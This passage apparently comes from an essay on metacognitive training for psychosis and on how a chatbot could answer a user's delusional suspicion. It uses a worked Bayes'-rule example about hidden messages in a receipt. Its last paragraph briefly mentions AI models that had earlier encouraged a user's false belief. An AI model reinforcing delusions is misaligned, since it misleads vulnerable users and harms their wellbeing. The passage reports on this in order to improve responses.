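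*Metacognitive training* uses group exercises, such as guessing what an incomplete picture shows, to let people see for themselves how a hasty judgement goes wrong. Penney, Sauvé and colleagues (2022) reviewed 43 studies with 1,816 participants in *Immediate and Sustained Outcomes and Moderators Associated With Metacognitive Training for Psychosis*. Delusions improved by 0.69 standard deviations, but measured reasoning biases improved by only 0.16, which fits Moritz and colleagues' point about therapies and haste. However, van Oosterhout, Krabbendam and colleagues found no benefit for delusions in a 2014 trial with 154 patients.

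These trials tested courses of treatment run by clinicians, so they lend only modest support to similar questions from a chatbot. But the questions also make sense by Bayes' rule, because each one asks for something that the likelihood ratio depends on. Take the user who asked ChatGPT to find hidden messages in a restaurant receipt. A useful reply would:

- say that the model has seen only this receipt and the user's account, so its opinion is not a second source of evidence;
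- offer an ordinary explanation, such as dish codes or a printer's standard layout;
- ask how often similar marks appear on other receipts;
- suggest a test whose result could count for or against the suspicion.

The test might be to look at a receipt that the restaurant gave to someone else. Suppose the same marks would appear on it with probability 0.95 if they are ordinary printing, but only 0.10 if they are messages meant for this user. Finding them would divide the odds that they are messages by 9.5, so a user who had reached a probability of 39 per cent would drop to about 6 per cent. Not finding them would multiply the odds by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and the suspicion would deserve a closer look.

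How the model makes the suggestion also matters, especially if it has already encouraged the belief. In Nicholls and colleagues' study, the safer models often took responsibility for their earlier replies before changing their approach, so that the user would not feel betrayed by the change.
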